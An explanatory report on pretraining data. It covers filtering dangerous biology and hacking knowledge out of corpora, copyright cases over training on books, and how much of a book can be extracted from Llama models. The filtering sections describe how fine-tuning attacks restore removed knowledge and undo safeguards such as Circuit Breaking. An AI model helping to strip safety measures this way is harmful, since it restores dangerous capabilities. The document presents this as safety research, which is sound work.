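| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were rated separately. On multiple choice, they scored nine or ten points above chance, which may reflect test-taking tricks or some remaining knowledge. General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology questions, by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't evidence that filtering improves a model.

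The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio, so the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Next the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the benchmark's collection of biology papers. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps, or weight adjustments, and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model.

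For comparison, the team added Circuit Breaking, one of the most tamper-resistant post-training safeguards, to the unfiltered model. It trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal activity, while the model processes other text as before. Without tampering, Circuit Breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but it was far weaker under fine-tuning. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because post-training mostly suppresses knowledge that remains in the weights, and a little more training can lift the suppression, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

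O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The attack was still small. It used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's training data, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, but suggest that good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That is only partly reassuring, because the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

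The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the mid-training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even false biology made the test answers easier to guess.

### Knowledge in the weights and in the prompt

Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models those questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

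Filtering kept certain facts out of the model's weights, but the model still learned from the rest of its corpus how to understand a scientific abstract. Removing a subject from the corpus therefore limits what a model can recall much more than what it can do with a document in its context, and a model with a search tool can find documents itself.

Circuit Breaking did interfere with this use of the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

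How much this matters depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argued in a footnote that someone with a search tool could read the dangerous material directly and would gain little from the model. O'Brien (2026) has since withdrawn that argument, saying it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He says he can program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments. He now worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and says filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe.

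The same weakness can be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of the missing material only for approved biologists.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. Suppose the pump firm's web page describes thirty products, and two paragraphs concern a pump for dialysis machines. A document filter aimed at medicine must keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject.

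They first needed labels for single tokens, which are hard to get, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. Language models described these features and picked out the medical ones, leaving 600 after a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 activated on it much more strongly than average. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

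Running this process on an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

The researchers tested two forms of token filtering during pretraining. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but drops their terms from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal drops the same terms and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Either way, the model still learns from the rest of the page. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering worsened the prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, but worsened the prediction of biology text less.

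The effect of filtering grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 as much pretraining computation to match the largest token-removal model on medical text, and about 1/30 as much to match the largest document-filtering model. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one model's response to a user included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

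But size also helped attackers, because larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to regain their medical ability. An unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, weakened even faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because the subjects, safeguards and measures all differed. A plausible reason for the gap is that O'Brien's team over-filtered on purpose, while Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed text against text removed by mistake.

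### Objections

Removing dual-use biology may also deprive researchers of a useful assistant. The small changes in general scores are only weak evidence against this, because school and college biology questions are a poor test of whether a model can help a virologist. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce this problem. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving approved users a version with the material trained back in, which would be fairly cheap for the developer.

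*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous knowledge in the model and controlling access to it. The model learns to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the provider's software adds and users can't type. This wouldn't protect an open-weight model, since whoever runs it could insert the marker.

Classifiers also miss some of the text they are meant to catch. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this lowers general performance somewhat. Even small leaks may matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In a 2025 experiment, staff at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, read samples of the text their filter had flagged and found that it matched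 the target. This check can find harmless text removed by mistake, but not harmful text that the filter missed.

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from general science, an objection readers raised when O'Brien presented the results online. Neither study tested this properly, because their models were too weak. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which may learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

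Earlier teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. They suggested that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this probably applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise facts that appear in only a few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

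Rathi and Radford's refusal test supports the distinction. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused few others. They think the task is easy because the model only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

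### Tests on larger models

Filtering has also been tried on models that process genes and proteins instead of ordinary text. The training data for two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excludes many viral sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that some of the relevant signals may already be present in the trained model.

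The largest language model in this debate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated hacking exercises. No open-weight model had done so before.

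This result is discouraging, but it is not a clean test of pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering may have come too late to affect most of what the model had learned. Hacking material is also much harder to separate from ordinary programming than virology papers are from the rest of the web. Nobody has yet published a controlled comparison like *Deep Ignorance* on a model anywhere near this size.

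### Who decides what to remove

The developer decides what to remove, often relying on choices that others have already made. In *Deep Ignorance*, the benchmark's experts defined the unwanted subject, a Llama model chose the filter terms, and the team set the cut-off. The cut-off alone greatly affected how much science stayed in the data. A pump firm would have no way of knowing that its page had been removed for mentioning two listed terms.

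The same technique can remove political or historical material. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword filters can suppress particular facts or events, while classifiers can target whole viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset also affects models later trained on it, possibly without their developers' knowledge.

Outsiders can check some of this work. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution, which makes it harder to see what they removed by mistake. Commercial developers usually reveal less. The safety filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that duplicates, personal data and sexual content were removed, but gives no amounts and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*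 (2026) notes that such reports often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes methods hard to compare. If a developer publishes its corpus, as the K2-Horizon team largely did, outsiders can at least search it for a subject and see whether it is missing. If the corpus is closed, they can only question the model, and a wrong answer could mean that the developer filtered the subject, trained the model to hide what it knows, or never collected the text.

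## Bartz v. Anthropic: who may train on books

Developers want books in a pretraining corpus because they are long, edited and coherent, but most recent books are under copyright. In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in a federal court in San Francisco for using their books without permission. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* calls the court's ruling the first substantive decision on how fair use applies to generative AI. The case then settled for $1.5 billion.

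### How Anthropic got its books

Anthropic started with pirated copies of books. According to Judge William Alsup's order of 23 June 2025, one of the company's founders downloaded Books3, the pirated collection that was also part of The Pile, in early 2021. That summer he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that shares books without permission. In 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic meant to keep all these files permanently, including books it had decided not to train on.

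In 2024 Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project and began spending many millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away, leaving one searchable digital file for each book bought.

For training, Anthropic picked books from this central library, copied them, cleaned the text and turned it into tokens. The authors didn't allege that Claude had given any user a copy of their books, and Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to prevent that. The ruling is therefore about copies made inside the company. The authors also contended that the model's weights held compressed copies of the books. That is a separate dispute, but Alsup assumed they were right and still ruled for Anthropic on training.

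### Four factors and three kinds of copying

The US Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair. Judges weigh them together, without a formula, and the party that did the copying has to prove that its use was fair. Alsup applied the factors separately to the copies used for training, the scans of purchased books and the pirated library.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
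|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The purpose factor depends largely on whether a use is "transformative", that is, whether it serves a different purpose from the original. Alsup found training "exceedingly transformative" and likened the model to a reader who learns to write from other people's books. He accepted the scans for a different reason. According to the summary quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with more convenient digital ones, without adding copies or passing any on. Alsup did not excuse the pirated library, because people normally pay for a permanent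 collection of books for general use.

When courts consider the nature of the work, they protect creative writing more strongly than factual writing. The authors had written novels and narrative non-fiction, so this factor counted against Anthropic throughout. The maker of our pump manual, which is mostly facts and instructions, would have a weaker argument here.

The third fair use factor is whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose. Although Anthropic copied whole books, Alsup accepted that training needs a great deal of complete text. The way pretraining works supports him, because every token is both a prediction target and context for later ones, so no part of a book is obviously dispensable.

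Under the fourth factor, the authors argued that training cost them licence fees and would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup rejected both arguments. He held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market in licences for training, and he compared the feared flood to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. The pirated files were different because each one took the place of a copy that Anthropic could have bought.

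Anthropic also argued that the pirated library should count as part of training and so be covered by the same defence, but Alsup rejected this. He wrote that buying a book later would not undo liability for having stolen it earlier, though it might reduce the damages. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reports that he sent the question of the pirated copies to trial.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

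The trial never took place, probably because of the damages Anthropic could have owed. Alsup had allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners, which exposed Anthropic to statutory damages across the class. The law sets these damages per work, so owners don't have to prove their losses. The amount usually starts at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works eventually listed, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion.

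The parties signed a settlement term sheet in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the terms. The $1.5 billion fund comes to about $3,100 per work before fees and costs, to be divided between authors and publishers. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works.

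Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but the list contains fewer than half a million works because the settlement covers only books with a standard book number (ISBN) or Amazon's equivalent that were also registered in time. Their owners must have registered them with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. Several Italian publishers were among those who objected to the list or the definition of the class. The judge overruled the objections, noting that owners of unlisted works keep their right to sue.

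Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the listed works. In return, the class gives up its claims over past copying for training, but keeps any claims about the model's outputs or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. One objector wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, and others wanted new licensing schemes. The judge found that such requests went beyond the settlement.

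Anthropic also stated, in a passage the order quotes, that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. If so, the company paid $1.5 billion for downloading and keeping books that it never used to train its commercial models. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to the price of training data. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that it also sets no precedent. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed the approval.

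### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which the company had downloaded from shadow libraries. Like Alsup, Chhabria ruled for the developer and found the training highly transformative. But his reasoning was very different, and he said that in many circumstances training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal.

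The judges disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the downloaded library as a separate use from training, while Chhabria thought a court had to judge the downloading in light of its purpose, which was training. Under Chhabria's approach, a pirated source still matters, for example if the download helps the pirate site, but it doesn't decide the case.

Their larger disagreement was over market dilution, the theory that large numbers of competing machine-made works harm the market for the originals even if none of them copies a sentence. Suppose ten authors write guides to pump repair and readers buy 1,000 guides a year, 100 from each author. A model trained on the ten guides then helps people publish hundreds more. If the new guides take 40 per cent of sales, each original author sells 60 guides a year and loses two-fifths of their income, even though nobody has pirated a guide or reproduced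 a passage.

Chhabria considered this the most promising argument against generative developers. He thought it would matter little for famous novelists, whose readers want that person's books, and much more for lesser-known writers and for typical romance or spy novels. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time. The authors lost because they had barely raised the theory and had offered no useful evidence for it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

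Alsup's position has a solid basis in older law. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves the ideas, facts and techniques free for rivals to use, so a new book that takes only those competes lawfully. If someone studied all ten pump guides and wrote a better one, the original authors would have no claim. On this view, producing such books faster and in greater numbers doesn't make the competition unlawful.

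The reply rests on the wording of the fourth factor, which covers the effect "of the use" on the market for the work. The use here is copying whole books into a corpus, and its effect includes any change in sales that the resulting model causes. The US Copyright Office accepted this reading in a May 2025 report, while admitting that it was uncharted territory. A developer needs a defence because it made copies, whereas a human author who studies ten guides has normally bought or borrowed them and needs no defence for reading.

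Authors may find this harm harder to prove than to argue in principle. An author has to show that machine-written books reduced sales and that training on protected books contributed to the loss. A model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text could also produce spy novels, though probably worse ones, so the relevant harm is only the additional harm from training on protected books. Removing one author's books from the corpus would leave the supply of machine-written books unchanged. The Supreme Court has offered a way around this last problem in earlier cases by asking what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread.

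Alsup and Chhabria agreed that the licence fees an owner might have charged for training should not count as harm. Every fair use leaves the owner without a possible fee, but that is a loss only if the law gives the owner the right to charge. The court has to decide whether that right exists, so counting the fee as harm assumes the answer. The argument is logically neat but fits awkwardly with the fact that some developers pay publishers for training data.

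### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court ruling on training and fair use concerned a search engine. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court judgments. Ross competed with Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross used these headnotes to help train its tool.

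The Montgomery-Reeves (2026) opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, describes the copying in detail. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the contractor's staff labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's program then learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

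A question with several candidate answers and human ratings looks much more like post-training data than like a pretraining corpus. The part that Ross took from Westlaw was valuable because it reflected the editors' judgment about what each case decided.

The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross had taken the material for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never displayed them. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best" because training was an intermediate step towards a competing product (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial…*, 2026).

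By contrast, the same court had recently sided with a website that republished, word for word, building standards that had become part of the law. Sterne Kessler, a law firm that followed the Ross appeal, explains that the site had the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. ASTM, which owns the standards, had also failed to prove that the site was taking over its market. Ross had trouble on both points, and conceded at the hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user.

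Licensing was also in dispute. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted…* recounts that in 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross. Alsup and Chhabria rejected that reasoning as circular a few months later. On appeal, a group of rightsholders called the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that Ross had undermined an established market in such licences, and also raised market dilution. The appeals court affirmed Bibas's order. In the opening summary of its reasons, the court cited direct competition and the similar purpose, which would count against Ross even if nobody had sold a licence for training data.

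Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's AI "was not a generative AI", because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing judgments. She called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". Unlike Ross, a language model developer can argue that its product writes new text for many purposes. The decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so the courts hearing the California and New York cases do not have to follow it.

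Its reasoning may still affect other cases. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the copyright industries' view. The point about intermediate steps is the most likely to carry over. A company that trains a model on a publisher's legal commentary and sells answers to the publisher's customers can hardly defend itself by arguing that it never showed them the commentary itself. That argument is much stronger for a novel that makes up a tiny part of a general corpus. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected the reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost at once.

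Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes an earlier step in the decision. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting it would amount to owning the idea. The organisation, which speaks for authors who want wide access to their work, says the court got this wrong. According to the opinion itself, Westlaw's editors generally follow the judge's language, but the ruling covered only 2,243 headnotes, which Bibas had picked because Ross's questions closely matched them and clearly differed from the judgments.

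### The case against OpenAI

The largest American dispute is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times*, other newspapers, and many authors. They say OpenAI copied millions of articles, as well as books from pirate libraries, and that ChatGPT can reproduce some of this text or summarise it closely enough to replace it. They also say OpenAI could have paid for the text, since it has bought licences from several other publishers.

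OpenAI replies that nobody owns the facts and patterns of language that training extracts, and that the resulting product has a different purpose from a newspaper or novel. It says that word-for-word reproduction is a rare fault and that the *Times* got its examples by prompting the model in ways ordinary users wouldn't.

This case, unlike Bartz, involves outputs. In October 2025 Stein allowed the authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels infringe copyright. New York's federal appeals court has long been willing to count lost licence fees if a market for the licence exists or is likely to develop. Publishers can point to signed deals, so the circularity argument may help OpenAI less there than it helped developers in California.

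The US government has filed a brief supporting fair use, which Stein can consider but needn't follow. Official support did not keep Ross from losing. Ross had pointed the appeals court to a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Stein does not appear to have decided yet whether either side should win on fair use without a trial.

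### The European opt-out

EU law sets more of the rules in advance. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of text or other data), unless the rightsholder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders can't opt out of.

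The outcome on piracy would be much the same in Europe. Files from LibGen are not lawfully accessible, and the general exception lets a company keep copies only for as long as mining requires, so Anthropic's permanent library would fail both conditions. The outcome for the scanned books is less certain. Anthropic had lawful access to them, but publishers such as Penguin Random House now print a notice on the copyright page reserving their rights. In Europe, that notice takes training on the book outside the general exception, though an American judge may still find the training fair.

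The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested these rules by suing LAION, the non-profit whose datasets helped train Stable Diffusion. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency to check whether it matched its caption, then listed the picture's web address in a dataset of nearly six billion images. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from using the site. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The court did not have to decide whether a reservation in plain language counts as machine-readable, but said it might well, since software can now interpret such language.

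Hamburg's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception covered LAION too, because the agency's wording had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the download took place. It also allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The two Hamburg courts disagree on whether plain language is enough to opt out. If it is, millions of websites have already done so; otherwise, most owners have reserved no rights until they add a signal that crawlers recognise.

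Both rulings concern making a dataset, and it is still unclear how far the exception covers the training that follows. The EU Court of Justice could decide this in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's chatbot, but it does not appear to have ruled yet. The AI Act suggests that the exception does cover training, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs.

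An opt-out also works better for the owner of a website than for the owner of a text. The pump firm can put a signal on its own site, but forty dealers have posted the same manual, and a crawler will find no reservation on a dealer's page unless that dealer has added one.

### Millions of owners, one set of weights

Ross needed material from one company, which could have named a price or refused. The works in a pretraining corpus have millions of owners, most of whom the developer can't identify. The Bartz settlement gives a rough idea of how much it costs to find them. The administrator drew on records from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants. It expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 per work. That is affordable for a book, but these works were the easiest to trace because they all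 had a book number and a copyright registration. Web pages seldom have either, and at $31 each, tracing a page's owner would cost far more than the page is worth to a developer.

Each work also contributes very little. A book of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one in every 116 million of the tokens used to pretrain the K2-Horizon flagship, which total 15.1 trillion. If a developer divided a $1 billion fund by tokens, the book would earn less than $9, compared with $3,100 in the settlement. Tokens are a crude measure, since a good textbook is presumably worth more than the same amount of advertising copy. But no plausible adjustment gives a single author much bargaining power, because the developer can always do without one book. Authors have had most success when they acted as a class, since the developer can't do without all of their books.

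Removing a book after training is the hardest part. Anthropic can easily delete a pirated file, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it. The sure remedy is to train a new model without the book, which would cost far more than one author lost. Unlearning methods are cheaper, but Rathi and Radford found them easier to reverse. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether they could use that power against a model depends partly on whether its weights count as a copy, and destroying the model would also destroy what it had learned from millions of other works. An opt-out doesn't help with a finished model either, because it only affects future crawling.

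## Harry Potter in Llama 3.1: training text stored in model weights

Whether a model's weights count as a copy of a book depends partly on how much of the book people can extract from them. For most books, they can extract very little. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, generated nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when researchers gave it the novel's first few words.

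### Why 50 tokens

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say a model has memorized a text if someone could rebuild a large part of it almost exactly from the model alone. Extraction means deliberately getting the model to output that text. Successful extraction is evidence of memorization, because words that weren't in the prompt must have come from the weights. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't memorized, since a different prompt might have worked.

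The weights hold no readable text. A passage is memorized when the model, given the words before it, assigns nearly every correct token a very high probability. The chance of generating a 50-token passage exactly is the product of the 50 probabilities:

P = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the probability P of the whole passage is 0.98⁵⁰, so it appears in about 36 per cent of samples. At 0.9 per token it appears in about 0.5 per cent of samples, and at 0.5 it practically never does. P also equals e raised to the power of −50 times the passage's average loss per token, the same measure that training minimises. A loss of 0.02 gives 36 per cent, and a loss of 0.105 gives 0.5 per cent. Ordinary prose rarely has losses this low, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

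Researchers usually require a match of about 50 tokens, or 37 words, because short matches happen by chance. Two repair manuals may both contain the words "switch off the power before" without one having copied the other. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible sentences, so coincidence is generally not a reasonable explanation for a 37-word match. But even a long match doesn't identify the source, because the same text may appear in many places. A model can output a publisher's entire copyright notice without having trained on a particular book, since thousands of others carry the same notice.

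### Two hundred books, fourteen models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorized text from 200 books. All the books came from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used in training its Llama models. The team selected 100 at random and hand-picked the other 100, which included famous titles, obscure ones and books by the authors suing Meta.

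For each book, a program took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. The program repeated this every ten characters, which came to about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. Because the team had the model's weights, it could calculate each probability directly instead of generating thousands of samples. It counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted passage.

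To check for false alarms, the team ran the same tests on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most probable of about 62,000 passages scored 13 orders of magnitude below it. The team also used a Books3 title by Ta-Nehisi Coates to test Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only passages that Coates quotes from other sources, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a Barack Obama speech. The threshold is therefore strict, and the published figures probably understate memorization.

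A later paper, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), sets a separate threshold for memorization for each book by pairing it with a similar book that the model never trained on. In one of the four pairs, the scores for the training book, *Killer Instinct*, overlapped almost completely with those for the book it was paired with, so the comparison showed effectively no memorization.

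The original study found very large differences between books and between models. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Meta and Pythia's developers trained all three models on Books3.

| Model | Book | Share extractable at 1% probability or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
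| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

For most of the 200 books, as for *Sandman Slim*, coverage was below 2 per cent even at the 0.1 per cent threshold. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. AI companies often cite averages like the 0.6 per cent figure when they call memorization a rare fault. Such an average is nearly irrelevant to a copyright owner, because a court asks what happened to a particular work.

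Measured coverage also depends on how much of the book the prompt contains. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage on Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. An estimate of how much of a book a model has memorized therefore applies only to the kind of test used.

This method is impractical for pirating a novel because the prompts contain half the book. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* in a single run. They started Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, keeping roughly the most probable continuation at each step. Once the opening had dropped out of the prompt, the model worked only from its own output, except that the program supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity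 to the 304-page book. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The team describes this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books it tested.

### Repetition, size and training length

Repetition is probably the main reason that a model memorizes one book and not another. Each time a passage appears in training, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to predict it, and passages from famous books appear often in quotations, reviews and fan sites. The seven largest models in the study, from four companies, had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both widely quoted online. Removing duplicates from a corpus helps, but it works best on whole documents. If 500 web pages quote the same paragraph but otherwise differ, a program that compares pages may keep all 500.

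Larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the Coates book, while the 8-billion-weight model in the same family had memorized far less. But on *Sandman Slim*, the smaller Pythia had slightly higher coverage than Llama 3.1 70B at the 50 per cent threshold, although the difference means little at such low levels.

The effect of training length is harder to isolate. At similar sizes, Llama 3 models memorized more than Llama 2 models, which memorized more than Llama 1 models. Meta also increased the number of training tokens with each generation, from about 1.4 trillion for the largest Llama 1 models to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Longer training can increase memorization because the model may process the same book several times. But Meta also changed the rest of its data between generations, which could explain some of the difference.

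Developers partly control these causes. Llama 3.1 70B had about 49 per cent coverage on *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 per cent for a DeepSeek model and 6 per cent for a Qwen model of similar size. The developers of those two models haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so the gap may come from the data, the training method or both.

### Commercial models

The Llama tests used base models, but commercial chatbots have had post-training and run behind safeguards meant to stop them from reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025, told the companies, waited 90 days, and published the results in January 2026.

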